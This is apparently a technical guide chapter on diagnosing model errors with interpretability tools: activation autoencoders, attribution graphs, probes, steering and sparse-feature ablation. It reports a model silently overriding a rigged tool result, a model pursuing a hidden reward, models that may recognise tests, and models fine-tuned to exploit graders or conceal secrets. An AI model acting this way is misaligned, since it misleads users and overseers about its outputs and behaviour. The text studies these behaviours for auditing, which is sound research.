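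The scoring methods also produced different circuits. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit found with only one method may therefore depend as much on the method as on the model.

These results are a serious problem for methods that switch off the components with the largest effect on failing inputs, because most of those components probably serve other tasks as well. They are less of a problem for methods that make a comparison, such as COAR, which subtracts a component's effect on reference examples, and Locate-Then-Correct, which compares wrong answers with right ones. When Shah and colleagues used COAR to *lower* accuracy on a single class, chain-link fences, ablating eight filters reduced it from 66% to 20% without noticeably affecting the other classes.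 A convolution filter is also a much smaller unit than an MLP block. A repair based on a single error may still not fix the next error of the same kind, though, because the neurons involved are inconsistent and may differ between the two.

### Checking that a component is the cause

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of such work. A component can look responsible for an error even when almost any other change to the model would have had a similar effect, so the most important check is to ablate random components for comparison.

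As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result, which makes the comparison demanding. In the large model, ablating the best random set raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 57.7%, while ablating the location heads raised it to 72.9%. At least 15 of the 25 points therefore depended on choosing the right heads. The evidence is much weaker in the base model, where ablating the best random set added 6.7 points and ablating the location heads added 11.9.

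A fair control also needs the same kinds of components, because removing an MLP block usually does more harm than removing a head. Li and Subramani match their random sets to the circuit in both number and type, and draw them from outside it. Their measure of a circuit's importance is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

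For Boolean logic this was low, even though the same components appeared in example after example. Consistency alone would have given the wrong impression.

Random controls can also show that a measure is misleading. Yeo and colleagues tested CLIP on pictures of men and women in various occupations. In the ten occupations with the largest gender gap, the base model's accuracy was on average 74 points higher for one gender than for the other. Their full method reduced this gap to 10.0 points. Applying both of its steps to random heads reduced the gap to 30.5 points, while ablating only the correct background heads reduced it to 43.9. A gap can shrink because the model gets better at the weaker group or worse at the stronger one, so engineers should check each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

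The engineer should also count the correct answers that a repair breaks. Switching off the location heads in the huge version of CLIP raised overall accuracy on the Waterbirds test set from 77.0% to 84.1%, but this hides a loss on waterbirds pictured on water. Of the 642 waterbirds on each background, the model classified about 39 more correctly on land and about 48 fewer on water. These counts are also net changes, so a repair that corrects 60 answers and breaks 50 looks the same as one that corrects ten and breaks none. It is better to compare the two versions of the model answer by answer, on inputs that were not used to choose the components.

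Activation patching can also test a suspected component in both directions. If the component causes an error, copying its activation from a successful run into a failed one should restore the right answer, and copying it from the failed run into the successful one should produce the mistake. If only the first works, the component can carry the right answer but may not be the source of the error. If neither works, the component can't yet be ruled out, because others may be compensating for the change. Patching several suspected components together can test for this.

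## Diagnosing language models and agents

At one stage of training, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced this to faulty training data. They did not suspect a particular component that they could ablate or patch, so they started with a tool that describes activations in English.

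### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* takes in one activation, at the point where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. If *h* is the activation and *z* is the text, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

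$$\mathcal{L} = E\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{Verbaliser}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that lets the reconstructor get closer to *h*.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

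An NLA's score is the share of the variation in activations that it recovers. Always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even a good description leaves out a fair amount.

### From Russian replies to malformed data

When one English prompt got a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

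The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a model after its main training) into English but left the responses in the original language. The model could then have learned to guess the original language from faint traces in the English. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. In the terms used for image classifiers, the model had probably learned a shortcut, and the spurious features were the traces of a foreign speaker.

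Finding the examples is good evidence for the diagnosis, though retraining without them would be a stronger test. The NLA's contribution is less clear. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) described the fault to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked each for five hypotheses. Over ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.1 put the malformed data first nine times. Claude Opus 4.5 put it first three times and among its top three six times. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, an engineer could probably have reached the same hypothesis by asking a language model, and searching the data would have confirmed it just as well.

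### A tool result that the model ignored

In its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes disregarded a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

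The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked the account with an *attribution graph*, a diagram that estimates how features inside a model influence each other and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, before the tool ran. It influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The two methods therefore agree on where the answer came from. Displaying the tool's output more clearly might not help a model that already has its own answer. Training or instructing the model to report disagreements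 between its answer and the tool's would make more sense.

### How far to trust the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text referred to a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens (words or parts of words). The rate of false statements did not fall during training.

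They also deleted individual statements from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any single statement. All of these tests concern statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, rather than statements about what the model is doing with the text, which are much harder to check.

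Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective doesn't test such statements. They imagine a description of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing. A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, which is weaker than explaining its role.

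The reconstructor does offer a way to test a claim about the activation's role. A researcher edits the description, reconstructs an activation from both versions, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z_{\text{original}})$$

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector, here a multiple of Δ, to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If the description of what the activation does is right, the behaviour should change to match the edit.

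Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector. In another test, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the end of a rhyme about half the time.

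Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment causally links the activation to the choice, but point out that it doesn't establish that the activation is a belief about rewards. The activation might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. An engineer who only wants to change the behaviour may not need to know which it represents. The question matters more when someone uses a description to argue that a model had a particular motive.

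### Signs that a model recognises a test

A capable language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users, even if the tasks were identical.

To check whether the model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and flagged the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 conversations (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and both were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of the conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

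The rate moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested. It also fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, although several of these differences were within the noise. But Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only exam-style formatting would respond the same way to all of these changes. The results show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a suspicion of being tested.

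The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. A conversation counts if even one of 50 descriptions refers to a test, so sampling more tokens would raise the figure. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model mentioned being tested in more conversations than the method flagged, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. Engineers can learn more by checking whether the model's behaviour changes when the prompt becomes more realistic. If it does, the original test result is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, whatever the reason for the change.

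NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of description, so describing every token is impractical in conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Engineers who fine-tune a model may be able to reuse an existing NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports largely positive evidence, across four models, that NLAs still work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for. It also uses NLAs to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This revealed the secret word for most models that had been fine-tuned to conceal one.

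### Why a familiar name can lead to an invented fact

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as the title of a paper a researcher never wrote. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to investigate one way this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model.

Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's. They then traced and graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there.

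The model did not know the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features, which appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed it, and the model answered "basketball".

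If this is right, artificially activating the "known answer" features should make the model invent an answer about Batkin. Activating them did make it name a seemingly random sport (sometimes chess). Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study whose name is less familiar, the model declined without any intervention.

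Familiarity with a name works here much like a spurious feature for knowing the answer. This suggests looking for errors on questions about obscure details of famous people's lives and work. An engineer can test for this pattern without access to the model's activations by asking equally obscure questions about famous and little-known people and comparing how often the model invents an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes that capture a small fraction of what the model does. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked were often large compared with the features' natural activity, which suggests that the graph contains only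 part of the mechanism. The Karpathy answer is one spontaneous error, so we don't know what share of invented facts has this cause.

### Web agents that invent page elements

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, receiving new information after each step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses live websites using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. At every step, the prompt includes a list of available actions and an instruction to choose only from that list. Of the agent's 2,071 actions across 300 tasks, 32.6% were not on the list.

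In many of these errors, the agent invented an element whose name suited the task but not the page, such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions, although it could have clicked "Shop".

Aghzal and colleagues trained probes to predict these errors from the model's activations. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80 on held-out tasks. They take this to mean that the error is already determined by then. But the probe could also be detecting a property of the page that makes errors likely, such as the lack of a search box, so the result doesn't show when the error is determined.

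Steering is a better test of whether the direction affects the output. If *w* is the probe's list of weights and *σ* the standard deviation of each number in the activation, the direction that points from "invented" towards "valid" is

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}$$

and a coefficient α sets how strongly to push along it. The best results came from a probe at layer 17, at the point where the agent starts to name the page element. The researchers tested it with the original prompts, which listed the actions in JSON (a common data format), and with prompts that presented the same actions as a numbered list.

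| Strength α | Errors fixed, original format | Valid actions broken, original format | Errors fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | – | – |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

If the rates for α = 40 held for the whole dataset, steering would fix about 278 of the 326 errors in every 1,000 actions and break about 47 of the 674 valid actions. The error rate would fall from 32.6% to 9.5%, and steering would cause about half of the remaining errors. At α = 20, the error rate would be 10.0% with only about 21 broken actions, so the weaker setting is probably better. These estimates are rough because, judging from the percentages, the test seems to have included only about 41 errors and 129 valid actions, and the results come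 from the best of six combinations of layer and position, each tried at five strengths.

Changing the format of the list reduced the fix rate by 24 to 34 percentage points, depending on the strength. The direction therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents the actions, so an engineer would need to retest it after even a small change to the agent's software.

### Why the agent's errors were hard to locate

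The same researchers tried to trace the errors to model components, with much less success. Their best attempt tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. By the same calculation, that is about 29 fixes and 16 new errors per 1,000 actions. Altering the ten heads that seemed most important for valid actions, along with three MLP blocks, fixed only 4.4% of the errors and broke 3.5% of the valid actions.

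Altering a single component could make a valid action fail, but it didn't reproduce the original problem. For example, amplifying one MLP block tenfold produced strings of meaningless characters, while the agent's natural errors were plausible names for things that weren't on the page. If disrupting a component causes a different kind of error from the one under investigation, that is only weak evidence that the component is responsible.

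Activation patching works best on two runs that differ in one respect, but such pairs were hard to create. The researchers tried removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. After a single step, the two runs had usually reached different pages, and the agent chose the same next action in both runs in only 28% of cases. The relevant part of the prompt also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated errors from valid actions had no clear connection to the behaviour.

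The study shows that an engineer can predict an error fairly well, and often prevent it, without knowing how the model produces it. It covers only one small model and one kind of error, so other agent failures may be less diffuse.

This error also has a much simpler remedy. Invented actions are by definition not on the list, so a few lines of code can catch every one before the agent acts and prompt the model to choose again. Probes and steering would be more valuable for errors that software can't detect, such as choosing a real button that leads to the wrong product.

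### Can activation readings predict what a prompt edit will do?

A diagnosis should let us predict what would happen if the supposed cause were absent. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to test three tools that read activations. Three of the researchers had helped develop NLAs, so the team had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

CHIVE is a system in which one language model investigates another. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator model then edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation of the behaviour.

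In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, without changing what the code did, only one response in 30 was wrong, which shows that the original names had caused most of the errors.

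Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction task. A predictor model receives the conversation, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also query a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, an NLA, or an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The table shows the AUC for three predictor models on 1,294 edits for Gemma.

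| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, with more or fewer queries, and after an overnight search for better ways to prompt the predictor.

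The predictors did use the tools, but the helpful and harmful effects roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA descriptions did not indicate that Gemma represented this limitation, so the predictor correctly became more confident that a reminder about what chatbots do would make no difference. In another, Gemma filled in a streaming channel name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, which led the predictor to expect, wrongly, that changing the default would have no effect.

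The main problem seems to be that the tools show what is present but not what causes what. The NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They contained looser supporting clues for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that had no effect, and the clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

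### Why an audit may be different

All three tools had done well in earlier experiments on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the agent could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such planted behaviour is easier to find because it appears in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, so it is hard to distinguish from the other details the model represents.

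Karvonen and colleagues discuss other differences from real audits in a blog post about the study. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, while auditors often study more elaborate behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the tools may be better at describing. Auditors also tend to look into unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average ones. They often want to know what the model represented, such as whether it registered that it was concealing something, rather than which edit would change its behaviour.

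These are reasonable qualifications, but the last one has limits, as the post notes. An auditor who is reassured that a model "viewed" a forbidden action as legitimate is assuming that the model would not have taken the action otherwise. That assumption is a prediction about how the model would behave if this view were edited out. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims from these readings as suggestive evidence only. They also note that most published audits don't compare the tools with a careful reading of the conversation, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

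CHIVE is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only behaviours that the investigator could explain with a clear change to the prompt. It therefore doesn't measure how well prompt edits work on language-model errors in general. CHIVE also didn't allow predictors to steer or patch the model, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict, so the negative result applies to reading activations and not to changing them.

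### A procedure that starts with prompt edits

An engineer who can rerun the model doesn't need to predict the effect of an edit and can simply try it. A complete CHIVE investigation, with 10 to 15 edits, cost about two dollars in fees for the investigator model, which is far cheaper than training an NLA. It therefore makes sense to proceed in this order:

1. **Measure the error.** Write a yes-or-no question that identifies the error in a single response, and rerun the original prompt about 30 times. If the error is rare, use more responses. For an agent, save the page, the list of actions and the history at the failing step, and rerun only that step, because later steps will soon diverge.

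2. **Change one thing at a time.** Read the conversation, ask a strong language model for possible causes, and test each with an edit that leaves everything else alone. As with edited images, include a control, such as renaming a different variable. If the same information appears in two places, as it did in the web agent's list and history, change both together as well as separately.

3. **Repeat the edits that seem to work.** If the true error rate is 50% both times, two batches of 30 responses will differ by 15 points or more about a quarter of the time. A 30-point difference has a chance of roughly 3%, but someone who tries 15 edits could easily come across one. A new batch of responses will usually expose a fluke.

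4. **Look for the source of the sensitivity.** An edit can show which words trigger an error without showing why the model responds to them. If the trigger is a quirk of the prompt, rewording it may be enough. If it keeps turning up in different prompts, search the training data for examples that would teach the same response.

5. **Read activations if the edits leave the cause unclear.** Look for themes that recur across several tokens and, above all, for content that isn't in the conversation. Treat each finding as a new hypothesis and test it with another edit, by steering or patching the model, or by searching the training data. Test a random direction or component as well.

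Some questions will still be difficult to settle this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. An engineer can make the prompt more realistic, but this may also change the task. Writing several realistic versions that differ in wording and detail helps. If the behaviour changes in the same way in all of them, test recognition becomes a more likely explanation than any one accidental change.

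## Removing an unwanted feature without retraining

Once an engineer knows that a model relies on a spurious feature, the simplest repair is to delete only that feature from the model's computation. This requires no new training data, so it is useful when every available example contains the same shortcut. For example, if all of a hospital's pneumonia cases come from one X-ray machine, the hospital has no images that would teach a model to ignore the machine.

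### Subtracting a direction

Suppose a direction *v* in the space of activations tracks the unwanted feature. An engineer can get *v* from the weights of a probe, or by taking the average activation on inputs with the feature and subtracting the average on inputs without it. The repair should turn each activation *h* into a new one, *h′*, that has no component along *v*, and should change it as little as possible otherwise. Moving *h* at right angles to *v* has no effect on *h·v*, so the smallest sufficient change lies entirely along *v*. That means *h′* = *h* − *cv* for some number *c*. Setting *h′·v* to zero gives *c* = *h·v*/‖*v*‖², and therefore

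$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v = \left(I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)h$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is the same for every input, so an engineer can compute it once and apply it whenever the model runs. (P-ClArC, which the next section compares with retraining, uses this kind of projection on image classifiers.)

In a two-dimensional example, a bird classifier represents water backgrounds along *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and waterbirds along the perpendicular direction *w* = (0.8, −0.6). A picture of a waterbird on water has the activation *h* = 5*v* + 5*w* = (7, 1). Since *h·v* = 5, removing the background means subtracting 5*v* = (3, 4), which leaves (4, −3) = 5*w*, the original waterbird component.

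Now suppose the waterbird direction is *w* = (1, 0) instead, so that it overlaps with the water direction (*v·w* = 0.6). The same picture gives *h* = (8, 4) and *h·v* = 8. Only 5 of those 8 units come from the water. The other 3 come from the bird, whose direction points partly the same way. Subtracting 8*v* leaves (3.2, −2.4), a vector of length 4, so the repair has removed all of the water and a fifth of the bird. For directions of length one, the share of the wanted signal that survives is

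$$\sqrt{1-(v\cdot w)^2}$$

which is 80% here, 44% when *v·w* is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. Later layers could amplify what is left, but they would amplify the noise along with it.

A sparse autoencoder can in principle avoid this loss. It estimates how much of each feature an activation contains, and ablating a feature subtracts only that amount. If it correctly estimated that (8, 4) contains 5 units of water and 5 of waterbird, subtracting 5*v* would leave (5, 0), the full waterbird component. This requires the autoencoder to have learned the right features and to measure them accurately.

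### How SHIFT works

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders in this way to repair a text classifier. Their method, SHIFT, is for cases where no labelled data is available to distinguish the spurious feature from the right answer.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. To build the classifier, they ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and averaged the activations of its second-last layer over all the words. They then trained a linear probe to predict profession from these averages.

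SHIFT begins by ranking the autoencoders' features by their effect on the classifier. Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders on the model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word before the first layer) and on the outputs of every layer. Let *m* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct profession. The effect of a feature with activation *a* is the change in *m* when the experimenter sets *a* to zero:

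$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a=0) - m(x)$$

To save computation, they estimated these effects with a version of Integrated Gradients. They added up each feature's effects over the words of a biography, averaged these sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features above a threshold.

The ranking uses only the biased data, where gender and profession both lead to the right answer, so a person has to distinguish the gender features from the profession features. For each feature, the researchers read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most strongly, and checked which words became more or less likely in the model's output when they ablated it. One feature responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN", so they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They judged 55 of the 67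 features irrelevant to profession.

The researchers then set those 55 features to zero wherever they occurred. They added back the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reproduce, so the ablation changed nothing else. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear probe on the same biased biographies. With most of the gender information gone, the probe had to learn from profession instead.

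### What it achieved on Bias in Bios

The table shows results on the balanced test set. Accuracy on gender measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "female". A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
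| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, probe retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck predicts the profession only from a biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT clearly beats this baseline, which is the fairest comparison because it also needs no balanced data. The methods in the two rows "chosen with gender labels" had an advantage over SHIFT because the researchers used the balanced set to find what most affected predictions of gender. Ablating neurons still worked poorly. The researchers had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

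Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns can also be used to calculate the classifier's accuracy where the gender shortcut gives the right answer (male professors and female nurses) and where it gives the wrong one (male nurses and female professors). If *P* is accuracy on profession and *G* is accuracy on gender, both in percent, average accuracy is *P* + (*G* − 50) on the first two groups and *P* − (*G* − 50) on the other two. These averages are 99.3% and 24.5% for the original classifier, and 92.5% and 84.5% after SHIFT, before any retraining. SHIFT therefore raised accuracy by 60 points where the shortcut had been wrong and lowered it by 7 points where it had been right. The classifier trained on balanced data also gets only 92.4% of male professors and female nurses right, so the original classifier probably owed those 7 points to the shortcut.

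(The same arithmetic casts doubt on one entry. The classifier with 55 features chosen by gender labels should average 84.2% on male nurses and female professors. If its accuracy on either group were 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. It is therefore unclear whether human judgment really beat the labels.)

### Is the task too easy?

Gender is unusually easy to remove from a biography because English indicates it with particular words. Marks and colleagues report that many of the features in their classifier simply detect gendered pronouns or names. If removing such features is enough to remove gender, the experiment provides little evidence about removing shortcuts that depend on the meaning of a whole passage.

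In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) ablated gender features in only some parts of Pythia-70M. The embedding is the most informative place to do this because the model has not yet combined words with their context, so a feature there can respond only to a single word or part of a word.

| Where they ablated gender features | Accuracy on profession |
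|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and all layers up to the probe | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers only | 84% |
| Last two layers before the probe | 81% |
| Last layer before the probe, with a newer type of autoencoder | 90% |

Word detectors alone accounted for 27 of the 29 points. An engineer who knew this could skip the autoencoders and delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A probe trained this way on an early layer of the same model does about as well as SHIFT with retraining.

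This is a serious objection to using Bias in Bios as evidence that removing a shortcut requires sparse autoencoders, but a weaker objection to SHIFT itself. The last row of the table shows that one good autoencoder late in the network also works, and SHIFT doesn't require a person to suspect gender beforehand, as deleting pronouns does. A harder test would use a shortcut that no list of words could capture, such as the subtle signs of a foreign speaker that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in Russian.

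The failure that SHIFT repaired in Pythia-70M may also be partly due to the model's small size. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, the probe relied mostly on profession even though it had seen only male professors and female nurses. It scored 86% on profession and 64% on gender. They therefore ablated the *profession* features, which gave them a larger effect to remove, and measured the improvement on gender. They also found that training the probe in large batches made it nearly ignore gender, so they chose smaller batches to make it learn both.

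### Spurious Correlation Removal

The same 2024 paper turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three *A* values are accuracies on the intended label after ablation, before ablation, and for a probe trained on the intended label without the bias. For SHIFT before retraining, *S* = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Because the score uses average accuracy, it can be high even when accuracy for one group is still low.

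A language model can replace the human judge, though it agreed only moderately with human labels. The faster version has no judge at all. It trains a second probe to detect the spurious property, and ranks feature *i* by

$$(d_i\cdot p)\,(\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-})$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction, *p* is the second probe's list of weights, and the last bracket is the feature's average activation on inputs with the property minus its average on inputs without it. Scores from the two versions correlated at 0.81. But the fast version needs labels for the spurious property, so it measures whether an autoencoder *separates* that property from the rest, and not whether a person could have discovered it.

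Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 autoencoders. They set features to zero because this is a more demanding test than steering. Zeroing removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all the features that carry it, whereas steering can change a model's behaviour by pushing hard on a few of them. On Gemma-2-2B, the best results came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together. Most other types did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, probably because a large dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, making it harder to find them all.

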